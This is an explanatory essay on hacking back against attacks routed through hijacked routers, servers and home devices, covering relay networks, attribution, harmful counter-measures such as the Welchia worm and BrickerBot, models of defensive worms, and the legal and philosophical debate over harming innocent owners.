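# Counter-attacks that hit hijacked computers: hacking back, innocent owners and rogue AI

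## How attacks come to run through other people's computers

Hacking back is striking at a computer outside one's own network in response to an attack, without the permission of that computer's owner. Its oldest difficulty is that the computer usually belongs to someone other than the attacker. Attackers usually reach a target through machines they have taken over from households, shops and companies, so the address a victim sees is very often that of another victim. A *hijacked machine* is a computer, router or server that an attacker controls without its owner's consent. A *bystander* is someone who took no part in the attack but owns or uses such a machine, or a system that depends on it. What anyone may do to a bystander's machine is a question of ethics, US law and international law, and it takes a new form if the intruder is an AI system running on someone else's hardware.

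### One attack through three relays

Suppose an attacker wants to log in to an engineering firm's network with a stolen password. The attacker rents a virtual server from a cloud company and uses it to connect to a hijacked router in a dentist's office abroad. That router connects to another hijacked router in a house across town from the firm, which connects to the firm's login page. Each machine in between is a *relay*, a hijacked or rented machine that passes on an attacker's traffic and hides where it came from.

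Data crosses the internet in packets, and every packet carries two numbers called IP addresses, one for the machine that sent it and one for its destination. When the attacker's packets reach the rented server, software there takes out the contents and sends them on in new packets, with the server's address as the source. The dentist's router does the same, and so does the router in the house. The firm's log therefore shows a time, a username and one IP address, the house's. The log is accurate, because the router in the house did send those packets, but nothing in it points to the dentist, the cloud company or the attacker.

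Real networks look much like this. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from the British National Cyber Security Centre that agencies from nine other countries co-signed, describes the standard layout. The attacker enters through one machine, typically a rented virtual server, passes through several hijacked devices, and leaves from an exit node. The exit node is usually in the same region as the target, which helps because a login from nearby looks ordinary. *Symbiotic parasites: the modern proxy ecosystem*, from Lumen, an American company that runs a large part of the internet's backbone, describes a fraudster in Vietnam with more than 2,000 rows of stolen card details. The fraudster's scripts selected home connections in Texas to commit fraud there.

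The address in the log can be forged, though less often than one might think. Clark and Landau explain in *Untangling Attribution* that routers use only a packet's destination address to forward it, and one experiment they cite found that nearly a third of internet customers could send packets with a false source address undetected. But replies go to the source address, so anyone who needs a reply, for example to log in or copy files, has to use an address that works. Forgery matters mainly for one-way floods of traffic. In one kind, the attacker puts the victim's address on queries to a DNS server (a machine that looks up internet names), and the server sends its answers to the victim. The victim's log then shows the address of a server that hasn't been hijacked and is answering what look like normal requests.

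Working backwards from the log is slow. Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, gives a hypothetical case in which George, at a keyboard in Greece, attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. The department's records show the address of Karen's computer. Investigators find out which internet provider holds that address and subpoena the customer's name. The provider may be unable to supply it, because some keep such records only briefly and some share one address among many customers at once. With a name, investigators can get a search warrant, examine Karen's computer, and perhaps find malware on it that periodically contacts an address in Greece. If the attacker uses three relays, they have to do this three times, quite possibly under three legal systems, and the trail can end at any of them.

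### Whose machines these are

The networks in the British advisory consist mostly of home and small-office routers. Each router belongs to a household, a small business or sometimes the internet provider that lent it to them, and it carries all of the building's internet traffic. Many are so old that the manufacturer has stopped issuing security updates. That was true of the Cisco and NetGear models in the KV Botnet, which the Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon used while preparing attacks on critical infrastructure. (A *botnet* is a group of hijacked machines controlled by one operator.) Russian state hackers also take over routers, and according to Ars Technica's *The US government warns that Russia state hackers are coming after your router* (2026), they and their Chinese counterparts have at times fought at length for control of devices that the other side already held.

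Attackers hijack fewer company servers, but they get more use out of each one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced that officials had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers, including hijacked WordPress sites. Such a site still belongs to the business that set it up and may still serve its customers while spreading malware to some of them. Lumen's annual threat report (2026) describes SystemBC, a network that turns high-bandwidth virtual servers into relays. One company owns such a server's hardware, another rents it, and the data on it may concern the renter's customers. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals move deeper into networks, hiding in edge infrastructure* reports that SystemBC has about 1,500 victims a day, with an average of 20 unpatched flaws each. One relay carried more than 16 gigabytes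 of other people's traffic in a day.

Attacks also run through home connections that somebody resells. A residential proxy service charges customers to send their traffic out through a stranger's home. Some of these strangers bought a device with the proxy software already on it, and others installed an app with proxy code hidden inside. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reported that a Chinese manufacturer had put the malware for a botnet called XCPE into its own television boxes. The malware also turned up in karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth devices. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), the household's own traffic may be flagged as suspicious or blocked by its service providers, and outsiders can reach other devices on the home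 network.

Some owners do agree to relay other people's traffic, for money. They are an awkward case, because they probably did not agree to a break-in, and the arrangement often breaches their internet provider's terms. It can also involve others who never agreed to it. Lumen points out that if someone with a paid proxy app on their phone joins a coffee shop's Wi-Fi, the shop's network becomes part of the service. The address in a victim's log is then the shop's.

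Attackers can also rent a cloud server instead of hijacking a computer. The cloud company still owns the hardware, and other customers' virtual servers commonly run on the same physical machine. Attackers use rented servers as entry points and as *command servers*, which send a botnet its orders. According to a US affidavit cited in Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm*, the command servers of the Kimwolf botnet were virtual machines at the cloud company DigitalOcean. Attackers commonly mix rented and hijacked machines. The relay network described in MITRE ATT&CK's *FLORAHOX Activity* combines rented servers, hijacked end-of-life routers and nodes of Tor, a volunteer-run anonymity system.

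The last machines are servers that the attackers control as their own. The security firm Mandiant lists them as part of a relay network, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Rely on Covert Proxy Networks to Evade Detection* adds that the Chinese networks' servers are mostly in China. A counter-attacker would most like to hit these servers, but they are the furthest from the machines in the victim's log. Even a counter-attack on a command server can hit the wrong group. Lumen describes how the Russian group Secret Blizzard got into command servers that Iranian and Pakistani hackers had set up, and used them to plant malware and collect data. A counter-attack meant for Russia would have hit those hackers, though few people would call them innocent.

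### How big the networks are

Published sizes run from about a thousand machines to millions, and they do not all count the same thing.

| Network | Size | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LapDogs (2025) | over 1,000 | home and small-office devices | ThaiCERT |
| Raptor Train (2024) | over 200,000 | devices | National Cyber Security Centre |
| XCPE (November 2026) | over 1.3 million | television boxes | Krebs |
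| Popa, run by the proxy company NetNut (2026) | nearly 1.5 million | addresses per day | Lumen |
| NetNut as a whole (July 2026) | at least 2 million | devices, estimated | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| IPIDEA (July 2026) | about 10 million | addresses per day | Lumen |

ThaiCERT's *LapDogs* (2025) describes a spying network of the same name. Spies can manage with few relays if the relays are in the right countries, whereas proxy sellers compete on volume. Lumen sees nearly 20 million IP addresses a day across more than 30 proxy botnets, and judges that in almost every case the owners did not join willingly. CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow* puts the total for all the botnets Lumen observes at nearly 60 million addresses, about a quarter of them in the United States.

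Counting internet addresses can overstate or understate the number of infected devices. Internet providers reassign home addresses, so one infected television box can appear under dozens of them in a year. This effect may be large, since Lumen counted 2,948,616 addresses for the Aisuru botnet over the whole of 2025 but 31,549 on an average day, a ratio of about 93 to 1. Some of that gap must be real turnover, as owners replace devices and attackers infect new ones, but the two totals alone don't show how much. Several infected devices in one home normally share a single address, which is one reason Lumen's researchers told CyberScoop that the true number of infected devices is much higher than their count. Adding up the counts for different botnets introduces another error, because one device can carry several infections and operators resell each other's machines.

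Google's figure for NetNut is 2 million devices, and Lumen's is 1.5 million addresses. The figures may differ because devices share addresses, because Lumen does not see all traffic, or because Lumen separately counted a pool of close to 400,000 daily addresses that it found behind NetNut's gateways. Google says the size of such networks is extremely challenging to estimate, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

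How often relay addresses change matters more to a bystander than how many relays there are. Mandiant found that a relay may keep its address for as little as 31 days, Computer Weekly reported. If the provider has since given that address to another customer, a counter-attack based on last month's log could reach a household whose devices never relayed anything.

### Which machine, and who is behind it

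People use the word "attribution" both for finding the machine that is sending an attack and for working out who is behind it. Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. In his story, the machine nearest the victim is Karen's and the person at the keyboard is George. The party ultimately responsible is unclear, because George belongs to a Russian crime group whose boss recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, and the friend complained about the San Francisco facility. It is clearer to speak of *locating* a machine and to keep *attribution* for working out which person, group or state is responsible.

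Locating is urgent and attribution mostly isn't. Clark and Landau take the case of a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which a botnet floods a website until it fails. To stop the flood, the defender needs the addresses of the machines sending it, at once, though not all of them, only enough to bring the traffic down to a level the site can handle. To bring the botnet's operator to justice, someone has to identify a person, and that can wait. A mistake in locating can also be cheap, provided the response is mild. If the defender drops traffic from an innocent address for a few minutes, somebody cannot reach one website for a few minutes. (Measures that act on the machine itself can cost its owner far more.)

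Finding the machine that sent an attack may barely help to find the attacker. In one week of June 2026, Google's analysts saw 316 separate clusters of hostile activity, including criminal and espionage groups, using what they believed were NetNut's exit nodes. According to the British advisory, several state-linked groups may share one relay network, and some networks also have legitimate customers. If a device has more than one infection, it can be unclear which botnet sent a given piece of traffic. An address doesn't identify the machine's innocent owner either, unless the provider supplies a name, so a victim can know exactly which machine to hit without knowing whether it is in a home or a clinic.

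### Hacking back and active defense

Victims who want to do more than block traffic can take a range of measures, but the terms for these are used inconsistently. The US Defense Department has used "active cyber defense" for measures that affect only the networks whose owners installed them. Others have used it to mean breaking into the attacker's system. Soesanto (2021), in *Hacking Back unpacked*, quotes both uses and concludes that the term is too ill-defined to help. He considers hacking back offensive and unrelated to defense. An essay from Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, applies "hack-backs" to a whole spectrum of eight tactics, including some that involve no hacking, such as recording all the traffic on one's own network.

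For bystanders, the most important feature of a defensive measure is where it acts. *Active defense* covers measures that go beyond guarding one's own network, from tracking beacons to hacking back. *Hacking back* means entering or disrupting a computer outside one's own network, without its owner's permission, in response to an attack, whether or not the owner is the attacker.

Some of Aspen Digital's tactics stay inside the victim's own network, such as decoy files that raise an alarm when an intruder opens them. The most aggressive tactics, flooding the attacker's network with traffic and planting malware on the attacker's computer, are plainly hacking back. Beacons and booby traps are harder to classify. A beacon is code hidden in a file that reports where the file has gone after a theft, and a booby trap wipes the computer the file was taken to. In both cases the thief carries the code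 out of the victim's network, but the code runs on whatever machine the stolen file has reached, which may be a relay.

Two of the best-known hack-backs went into relays. In the 1980s Cliff Stoll, at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, noticed that an intruder was reaching his system from the network of the MITRE Corporation, another victim. To find out how, Stoll dialled into MITRE's network, which needed no password. He looked around for an hour and found a program the intruder had left to collect logins. He warned MITRE but did not admit how he knew. In 2003 Shawn Carpenter, a security analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, set out decoy documents for a group that had broken into the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, and followed the group to a server in South Korea. He got in by repeatedly guessing its password, and found gigabytes of documents stolen from US defense programs. A booby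 trap in any of those files could have gone off on that server, whoever owned it. After ten months the trail ended at three routers in the Chinese province of Guangdong. The FBI and Army counterintelligence used what Carpenter found, and Soesanto treats his case as the model of a hack-back that went right.

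## What a counter-attack does to a hijacked machine

Counter-measures range from those that leave a hijacked machine running exactly as before to those that damage it beyond repair. Most work only if the defender knows something about the machine, and the defender usually has to know much more to avoid harming its innocent owner.

### Collecting information

A beacon does the least to the machine it reaches, and can be as simple as a link hidden in a document. When someone opens a stolen copy, the program that displays it fetches the link from the defender's server, which records the time and the IP address. The defender has to guess which document a thief will take, but doesn't need to know anything about the machine where it ends up. The beacon changes nothing else on that machine, so it does almost no direct harm. The defender can still cause harm later by treating the address as the thief's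 when it belongs to a relay, or to a lawyer who received the file legitimately.

A defender who wants to read files on a hijacked machine has to get in with a known password or through a security flaw. Lemos, in *Why the hack-back is still the worst idea in cybersecurity*, reports that some security researchers have logged into command servers to gather information on attackers. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Lemos that hacking back, like international bribery, is illegal but happens anyway. A careful defender can leave everything running but will still see whatever is on the machine. An office computer might hold payroll or patient records, and a relay might hold other victims' documents, like those Carpenter found in South Korea. The defender's access can also leave entries in the machine's logs, so an owner who later investigates the break-in may find traces of two intruders and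 be unable to tell which one took what.

### Changing the software

Stopping a process means ending a running program without removing it from the disk. The defender needs enough control of the machine to do this, and has to pick the right program. A program's name is not enough to identify it. The Welchia worm of 2003, also known as Nachi, copied itself to a file called Dllhost.exe, the name of a genuine part of Windows. According to Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm*, the genuine file on Windows XP was 4,608 bytes long and sat in the System32 folder, while the worm's file was typically over 10,000 bytes and in a subfolder called Wins. A defender who stopped every process with that name could have stopped part of Windows too. Even if the defender stops the right process, the malware may start again at the next reboot.

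Deleting the malware's files prevents that. But deletion is hard to undo, so the defender has to know which files belong to the malware and whether anything else needs them. If the attacker has replaced a system file with an altered copy, deleting the copy can break the system. Deletion can also destroy evidence that the owner needs to find out what the attacker took. (Police who remove malware under a court order typically stop the process and delete the files.)

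Patching closes the flaw that let the attacker in, so it also keeps out others who try the same route. It requires the most knowledge, because the defender needs to know the operating system's version and language, and should know which other programs the patch might break. Even owners often don't know what a patch will break, so they test it first. In August 2003 the US Navy was still testing a Microsoft patch that had been out for a month. An officer explained in Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) that bad experiences with earlier patches had made the Navy cautious. A stranger who patches a machine from outside skips that test and may restart the machine in the middle of a task.

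### The Welchia worm

The patch the Navy was testing fixed a flaw in Remote Procedure Call, a Windows service that lets one computer run a function on another. On 11 August 2003 someone released Blaster, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help) that exploited the flaw. It hit more than 120,000 unpatched computers in the first 36 hours, according to *Information Security* (Dacey, 2003), testimony to Congress from the US General Accounting Office. Blaster could crash Windows, and its author had programmed it to attack the website where Microsoft distributed patches.

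Welchia appeared a week after Blaster and got in through the same flaw. According to the security company F-Secure, it looked for a running process with "msblast" in its name, stopped it, deleted Blaster's file, and then tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. Nobody had asked the owners, but the design looks like an attempt to help them.

Welchia's patching went wrong in several ways. Its list of download addresses covered only the English, Korean and two Chinese versions of Windows, so a French or Spanish machine presumably got the worm but no patch. Microsoft warned that even when the download succeeded, the worm installed the patch improperly, which could leave the machine vulnerable and cause trouble when the owner tried to install the patch. The system log could still list the patch as installed, so an administrator who relied on the log might have thought the machine was safe.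 Welchia also spread through a second flaw, in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft's description of the worm mentions no attempt to patch that flaw.

Welchia's traffic did more damage than its patching. To find new machines, every infected machine sent out large numbers of pings, short messages that check whether there is a computer at a given address. In *Urgent*, a notice to university security staff, Pearson (2003) passed on reports of serious network degradation at several universities, some of which had blocked all such messages. In *Re*, a reply from Oakland University in Michigan, Rowe (2003) wrote that the pings had effectively stopped all traffic there, on top of the effects of a power cut. Companies had the same trouble. Welchia seemed to have been written to clean up after Blaster, but in ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat*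 (2003), a manager at the antivirus company Symantec complained that it was keeping administrators from doing that work.

The Navy escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognized that worm, but the software did not recognize Welchia, a worm written to remove Blaster. Welchia infected thousands of the Navy's machines and nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs. The Navy's contractor had connected 96,815 users to the network by then, so perhaps half of them were affected. Weaver (2003), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, cited a press report that three quarters of the network was unusable, and called this the final nail in the coffin of defensive worms. The Department of Veterans Affairs coped with Blaster, but its network could not handle Welchia, according to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003).

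Some of the harm reached people who had no infected machine. In September, Welchia got into the State Department's unclassified network in Washington, and officials quarantined the network behind the system that checks visa applicants against nearly 15 million records. The system was down from noon to 9 p.m., so no visas could be issued during that time. According to an internal message quoted in CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System*, the cause was a virus in the system itself, but a spokeswoman denied this in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* and said the shutdown was purely a precaution. The worm also infected cash machines at two banks, and an unknown number of machines shut down, their manufacturer, Diebold, admitted in Finextra's *Diebold takes virus protection measures after worm spreads to cash machines*.

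Welchia probably removed Blaster from many computers, but nobody seems to have counted them, so it is hard to say whether it did more good than harm. Some officials blamed their own slow patching more than the worm. The Veterans Affairs security chief told Nextgov that there was no excuse for the unpatched systems. That criticism of the department is fair, but it does little to defend whoever released Welchia, because the worm could only enter unpatched machines.

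### Flooding and permanent disabling

Welchia flooded networks by accident, but a defender can also flood a machine on purpose, sending it more traffic than its connection can carry so that it can't take part in an attack. This takes less knowledge than any other counter-attack except a beacon, because the defender needs only an address and doesn't have to break in. The malware stays on the machine and can resume work when the flood stops. Meanwhile, everyone who uses the connection is offline, including anyone whose phone runs over the internet, and neighbors may be affected too if the flood fills a line they share. If the address is forged or out of date, the flood hits someone who had no part in the attack. Chris Porter of the security company FireEye told Lemos that if hacking back became standard, sophisticated attackers would lead their victims to strike the wrong people.

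Permanently disabling a device, or "bricking" it, means it won't start again. The usual method is to break in and overwrite the storage that holds the device's software. The defender needs a way in and the right commands for that kind of device. To do it responsibly, the defender would also have to know what the device is for and what would happen to people if it stopped working.

BrickerBot, which the security company Radware described in April 2017, bricked large numbers of routers, cameras and other small devices that still accepted their factory passwords. The Mirai botnet had used the same weakness in 2016 to take over devices and launch some of the largest floods of traffic seen until then. BrickerBot logged in, overwrote the storage with random data, cut the internet connection and restarted the device. Most owners had no practical way to repair their devices.

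BrickerBot's author, who used the name Janit0r, said he wanted to get insecure devices off the internet before criminals could use them. When he announced his retirement in December 2017, he claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices. Nobody has confirmed that number, and he had reason to exaggerate it. Customers of Sierra Tel, a small telephone company in California, lost service in April 2017 when their modems failed, and Janit0r said BrickerBot had been active on them.

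BrickerBot chose its targets by their passwords, not by what they were doing, so some of the devices it destroyed had probably never attacked anyone. Their owners lost working devices because a stranger thought someone else would probably misuse them. A bricked camera can't join a botnet, but that benefit may not have lasted, since an owner who didn't know why the camera died could easily buy the same model again and leave the password unchanged.

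### One failure in a thousand

Much gentler commands can also break machines if a defender sends them to enough of them. A clean-up command that breaks 0.1% of machines would cause 100 outages if sent to 100,000 hijacked ones. Testing may not reveal the problem. If the defender first tries the command on 1,000 similar machines, there is about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that none of them breaks. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 test machines.

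The harm from 100 outages depends on which machines break. If they are all television boxes, 100 households lose television for an evening and pay for a new box. Now suppose that 100 of the 100,000 machines are routers in clinics. If failures are random, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one clinic goes offline. But failures tend to follow a particular model or software version, because identical devices react to a command in the same way. If one supplier sold the same router to all 100 clinics, and that is the model the command breaks, every outage is at a clinic, even though the failure rate is still 0.1%.

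The defender can sometimes identify a device's model by probing it, and can leave models that did badly in tests out of the counter-attack. Finding out what a device is for is harder, and a botnet like XCPE can include telehealth devices as well as television boxes.

### Microsoft and the No-IP domains

A defender can also cut hijacked machines off from whoever controls them without touching the machines themselves. Malware often finds its command server by looking up a domain name, so whoever controls the name can redirect the malware to another server. In 2014 Microsoft tried this against two malicious programs, NJrat and NJw0rm, that had infected millions of computers. According to Lemos, 93% of this malware communicated through No-IP, a free service run by the company Vitalwerks. Such services give a lasting name to a computer whose IP address keeps changing, which is useful to people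 who want to check a camera at home and to criminals who keep moving a command server.

Microsoft obtained a temporary restraining order and took control of 23 of No-IP's domains. It did not warn No-IP's operator, Vitalwerks, because it believed the company was cooperating with the malware's operators. Vitalwerks had not realized that attackers were using its network. Microsoft planned to redirect the domains' traffic to its own servers and pick out the malware there. This disrupted the malware but also cut off legitimate customers on the same domains. Nine days later the two companies settled, and Microsoft apologized for the outages, which it blamed on a technical error.

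The court order made Microsoft's seizure of the domains lawful, but the servers still failed. People could lose service without having any malware, because they used the same naming service as a criminal. A command to a hijacked machine affects that machine and whoever depends on it, whereas seizing a domain affects everyone with a name under it. The seizure was reversible, unlike most of BrickerBot's damage. Microsoft might have avoided the outages by asking Vitalwerks to block the malicious names, but if its suspicion of Vitalwerks had been right, the request would have tipped off the criminals.

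### Mathematical models of defensive worms

The idea of a helpful worm survived Welchia and has returned in proposals for AI-driven counter-worms. Ordinary antivirus software cleans only the machine it runs on, while malware spreads through the connections between machines. A helpful worm is appealing because it would spread through those connections too. Xu, Lu and Li (2013), in *A Stochastic Model of Active Cyber Defense Dynamics*, worked out when such a worm would beat the malware.

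In their model a network is a set of computers, some of which are linked as neighbors. Each computer is either secure or compromised. Compromised computers attack their neighbors, and secure computers send the defensive worm to theirs. For a computer $v$, let $B_v$ be the probability that it is secure at a given time, and let $x_v$ be the average of that probability over its neighbors. If $v$ is compromised, it becomes secure at a rate $f(x_v)$, which rises from 0 when none of its neighbors is secure to 1 when all of them are. If $v$ is secure, it becomes compromised at the rate $1 - f(x_v)$. The probability therefore gains $f(x_v)(1 - B_v)$ and loses $(1 - f(x_v))B_v$, which simplifies to

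$$\frac{dB_v}{dt} = f(x_v) - B_v$$

The shape of $f$ represents the balance of power between the worm and the malware. In the simplest version, $f$ is 0 when $x_v$ is below a threshold $\sigma$ and 1 when it is above. If $x_v$ starts above $\sigma$ for every computer, it stays there and every $B_v$ climbs toward 1, so the worm cleans the whole network. If $x_v$ starts below $\sigma$ everywhere, the attacker takes the whole network. In simulations of 2,000 computers with $\sigma = 1/3$, the defender won when 40% started secure and lost when 20% did. A defender who is short of the threshold has to clean some machines by hand before releasing the worm. If a network consists of loosely connected clusters, the worm may clean some and lose the others.

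There is no threshold if $f(x)$ is greater than $x$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. For example, if $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$ and each computer in a network starts with a 2% chance of being secure, then $f$ is about 0.14, so $B_v$ grows at a rate of about 0.12 and keeps growing until every computer is clean. Xu and colleagues conclude that a defender with this advantage always cleans the entire network, whatever its structure. If $f(x)$ is instead less than $x$ throughout that range, as with $f(x) = x^2$, the defender loses every computer, even when each starts with a 98% chance of being secure.

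Zheng, Lu and Xu (2015), in *Active Cyber Defense Dynamics Exhibiting Rich Phenomena*, gave the attacker a separate function $g$, so that

$$\frac{dB_v}{dt} = f(x_v)(1 - B_v) - g(x_v)B_v$$

In one of their examples, $f(x) = x^2 + x/2$ and $g(x) = 1 - x$. If all computers start with the same probability $B$ of being secure, the right-hand side becomes $B(1 - B)(B - 1/2)$, which is positive when $B$ is above one half and negative below it. A network that starts 51% secure therefore ends up entirely clean, while one that starts 49% secure ends up entirely compromised. A defender would need a very good estimate of the starting point to predict the outcome.

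Their best-known finding is that the contest can become chaotic. They used $f(x) = 4x(1 - x)$ and $g(x) = \nu^2(x - 1/2)^2$, where $\nu$ sets the strength of the attack. At $\nu = 3$ the network settles with 70% of its computers secure. Above about 3.8 the share swings up and down without settling. Above 5 it is chaotic, which means that nearly identical starting points diverge exponentially, so nobody can predict the network's state for long.

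The chaos result deserves less weight than the threshold because the functions behind it are odd. When all of a computer's neighbors are secure, this $g$ is as high as when none of them is, and $f$ is zero. Yet the paper requires $g(1) = 0$ because an attack has to come from a compromised computer. The example proves that equations of this form can be chaotic, but it is weak evidence that a real contest between worms would be.

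None of this work is meant to justify releasing a worm on the internet. Zheng and colleagues want defensive worms to stay inside the defender's own network, because the addresses an attack comes from may belong to other victims. They suggest signing the worms digitally so that the organization's firewall can recognize them and stop them from leaving. Xu (2020), in *Cybersecurity Dynamics*, also says that this kind of active defense is not hacking back, and adds that a lack of real-world data has hindered efforts to test the models' assumptions.

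The models treat every computer as either secure or compromised, which is their main problem for a bystander. They leave out machines that the cure has broken and the traffic that the worm creates. If Welchia had patched a Navy PC properly, the models would count that PC as secure, even while its user could not load a web page.

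## Whether victims may strike machines owned by innocent people

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether victims should risk a counter-attack that may break a stranger's router. The best-known exchange is between Stewart Baker, Orin Kerr and Eugene Volokh in *The Hackback Debate*, a collection of blog posts from 2007 and 2012. Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, wants a limited right to hack back. Kerr, a law professor who used to prosecute computer crime, opposes one. Volokh, also a law professor, thinks some of the usual objections are hasty but that hijacked machines raise special problems.

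### Police, property and better tracing

Baker would let companies hire their own investigators and have the government regulate them. A counter-hack works best while the attacker is online, so somebody has to be watching the victim's network at that moment. Baker doubts that the US government has enough skilled people to do this for every large company, and he thinks few companies would want government agents in their networks anyway.

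In *Ethics of Hacking Back* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Lin quotes an FBI official who admitted that the bureau often advised ransomware victims to pay. Lin takes no side, but he sets out a political argument that starts from such failures. Citizens give up the power to use force privately in return for the state's protection, so if the state can't protect them from a threat, part of that power may return to them. This might explain why a victim may act without the state, but not why the victim may act against a bystander, who gave up the same power and got the same poor protection.

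Some victims have hacked back with good results. *Active Defense* (Glosson 2015), a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, describes how Google responded to a Chinese intrusion in 2009. Google's security team broke into a server that the hackers were using, found evidence of attacks on other American companies, and shared it with the authorities. Facebook took over and disabled the main command server of a gang called Koobface, which had been infecting Facebook users' computers. Glosson contrasts these cases with one from 2008, when researchers found a way to make the Kraken botnet's malware remove itself from many of its 400,000 machines but didn't use it because they weren't sure that doing so was legal.

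Glosson says there are no examples of the harm that opponents of hacking back fear. The lack of examples is weak evidence that the harm is rare, because companies publicize their successes and an owner whose server failed would rarely learn that a hack-back was the cause. Nobody knows how many hack-backs there have been. Kello, in *Private Sector Cyberweapons*, cites a poll at a 2012 security conference in which 36% of 181 people said they had hacked in retaliation at least once. But Steptoe, in *Taking the Offense to Defend Networks Another Perspective*, complains that reports of companies striking back never come from the companies themselves and never give specifics.

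Volokh treats hacking back as a form of self-defense rather than vigilantism, because American law has always let people use some force to stop an attack on their property, as long as they are not punishing anyone. He doesn't think it matters that Congress left this exception out of the computer-crime statute, because the federal assault statute doesn't mention self-defense either, and courts still allow it. Kerr's reply, which LexBlog reprints in full, is that courts have to ask what Congress would have wanted for each crime. He knows of no evidence that anyone in Congress had heard of hacking back when it passed the law in 1986. He also found only about 30 federal cases on defense of property, almost all about physical assaults. Volokh suspects that such cases are rare because federal prosecutors seldom charge people for something like punching a briefcase thief.

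Even if Volokh is right, the defense may not cover harm to bystanders. The treatise he quotes justifies conduct that harms "the aggressor", and the owner of a hijacked router isn't one. The law also generally forbids lethal force in defense of property. Volokh asks whether disabling a hijacked computer in a hospital, an airport or an emergency call center would count as lethal force, and how a defender could tell what the computer was for, but he doesn't claim to know the answers.

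Baker and Kerr disagree mainly about the word "authorization" in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids access to a computer "without authorization" but doesn't define the term. Baker thinks victims have a right to pursue their stolen data, and that courts could treat this right as authorization to access even a bystander's machine. Kerr answers that the owner of a computer decides who may enter it, just as the owner of a house does. If a neighbor has borrowed someone's baseball glove, the glove's owner may not break into the neighbor's house to get it back. Kerr also warns that Baker's reading would let copyright holders search the computer of anyone they suspected of piracy. Baker says courts could prevent this, for example by requiring probable cause. Glosson finds both positions plausible but expects a court would side with Kerr.

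Baker also thinks that tracing has become easier. In 2012 student interns at the security company Matasano found security holes in the tools that attackers use to control hijacked machines remotely. Baker reasons that an attacker has to stay connected to use such a tool, so a defender who exploited the holes might reach the attacker's own computer through any number of relays. He adds that some attackers seem to have begun using their own machines. Attackers often do so for command servers, but much less often for relays.

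Baker asks what more a bystander has to lose if a defender follows the trail into their machine, given that the attacker is already using it freely. He adds that the machine's records could identify hundreds of other victims who don't know they have been attacked. His point about other victims is strong, but the one about the owner is weaker, because one intrusion doesn't entitle someone else to look through the machine, and the attacker may never have opened the payroll files that a defender comes across. Baker's argument also covers little more than looking, since he writes that "all bets are off" if the defender damages the bystander's machine.

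### Misdirected strikes, escalation and spoiled investigations

Kerr's strongest objection is that attackers would exploit a right to hack back. Someone who wanted to hurt a company could route attacks through its computers and wait for the victims to strike those computers, which Kerr calls a bankshot. An attacker could also flood company A with traffic that seemed to come from company B, and leave the two to fight each other. Defenders could avoid some of these traps by checking carefully before striking. But checking takes time, and much of the case for letting victims act is that they are faster than the police.

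Kello, a political scientist at Oxford, takes the benefits of private hacking back more seriously than most of its opponents do. Companies could stop attacks before they arrived. Governments could draw on skilled people they can't afford to hire, and could more easily deny their own operations. A multinational company could also respond for itself when it was unclear which government should. When hackers attacked Sony's American film studio in 2014, for example, either Washington or Tokyo might have acted.

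Kello still concludes that the risks are greater. He thinks harm to third parties is almost inevitable, because forged addresses will sometimes mislead defenders, and even when defenders find the right machine, they will sometimes harm its innocent owner. He worries most about conflict between states. In one of his scenarios, an attacker in country B forges the address of a machine in country C. A company in country A strikes that machine, and C's government retaliates against both the company and country A. In another, two governments are trying to end an exchange of cyberattacks, but companies they recruited keep striking, and each government blames the other. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they show how a private strike could start a crisis but not how likely that is.

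Attackers may also retaliate against the victim. Glosson quotes the consultant Jeffrey Carr, who warned that after a hack-back, a thief who came only to steal might destroy the whole network. Glosson answers that letting each company judge this danger is better than imposing a general ban. That is a fair answer when only the company would suffer, but in Kello's scenarios much of the harm falls on other people, and the company has little reason to take it into account.

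Hacking back can also spoil an investigation. If police are watching a command server, a victim who shuts it down ends the surveillance and warns the operator. Even a victim who only looks around may alter records that prosecutors need, and a defense lawyer can then question who put them there. Baker could reply that in most cases there is no investigation to spoil, and that Google's break-in gave the authorities evidence they might not have found. Asking the police first would avoid the worst conflicts with their investigations. Glosson writes that Baker and Kerr later agreed that a law enforcement agency could lend a company its legal authority to pursue an attacker.

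Official permission wouldn't make a strike more accurate, though. In *On Hacking Back*, Schneier (2025) quotes John Carlin, a former Justice Department lawyer who wrote the Aspen Digital essay on hack-backs. Carlin concludes that companies should be cautious even with government authorization, because they may still identify the wrong party, cause collateral damage or provoke retaliation.

### Innocent threats

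Philosophers have long discussed people who endanger others through no fault of their own. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines that someone throws a man down a well at a person at the bottom. The falling man has done nothing wrong, but he will crush the person below unless that person destroys him with a ray gun. Nozick calls him an *innocent threat* and leaves open whether the person may fire.

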